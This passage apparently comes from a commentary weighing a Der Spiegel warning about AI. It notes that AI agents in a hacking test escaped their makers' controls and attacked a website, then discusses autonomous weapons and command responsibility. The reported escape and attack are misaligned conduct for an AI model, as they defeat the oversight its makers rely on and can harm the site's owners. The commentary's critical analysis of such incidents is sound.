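The agents' behaviour supports the more modest part of *Der Spiegel*'s warning, that AI systems can escape controls their makers thought sufficient. It does not prove the magazine right about the apocalypse, since the agents were already in a hacking test and attacked a website. It provides little evidence about whether such an escape would ever kill anyone.

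The critics' position is also hard to reconcile with their complaint about terminology. They want *Der Spiegel* to speak of autonomous weapon systems, which by definition are weapons for which no person decides on the individual target. A commander who launches such a weapon is responsible for the launch but may not know whom it will kill. Much of the diplomats' argument in Geneva is about this problem.
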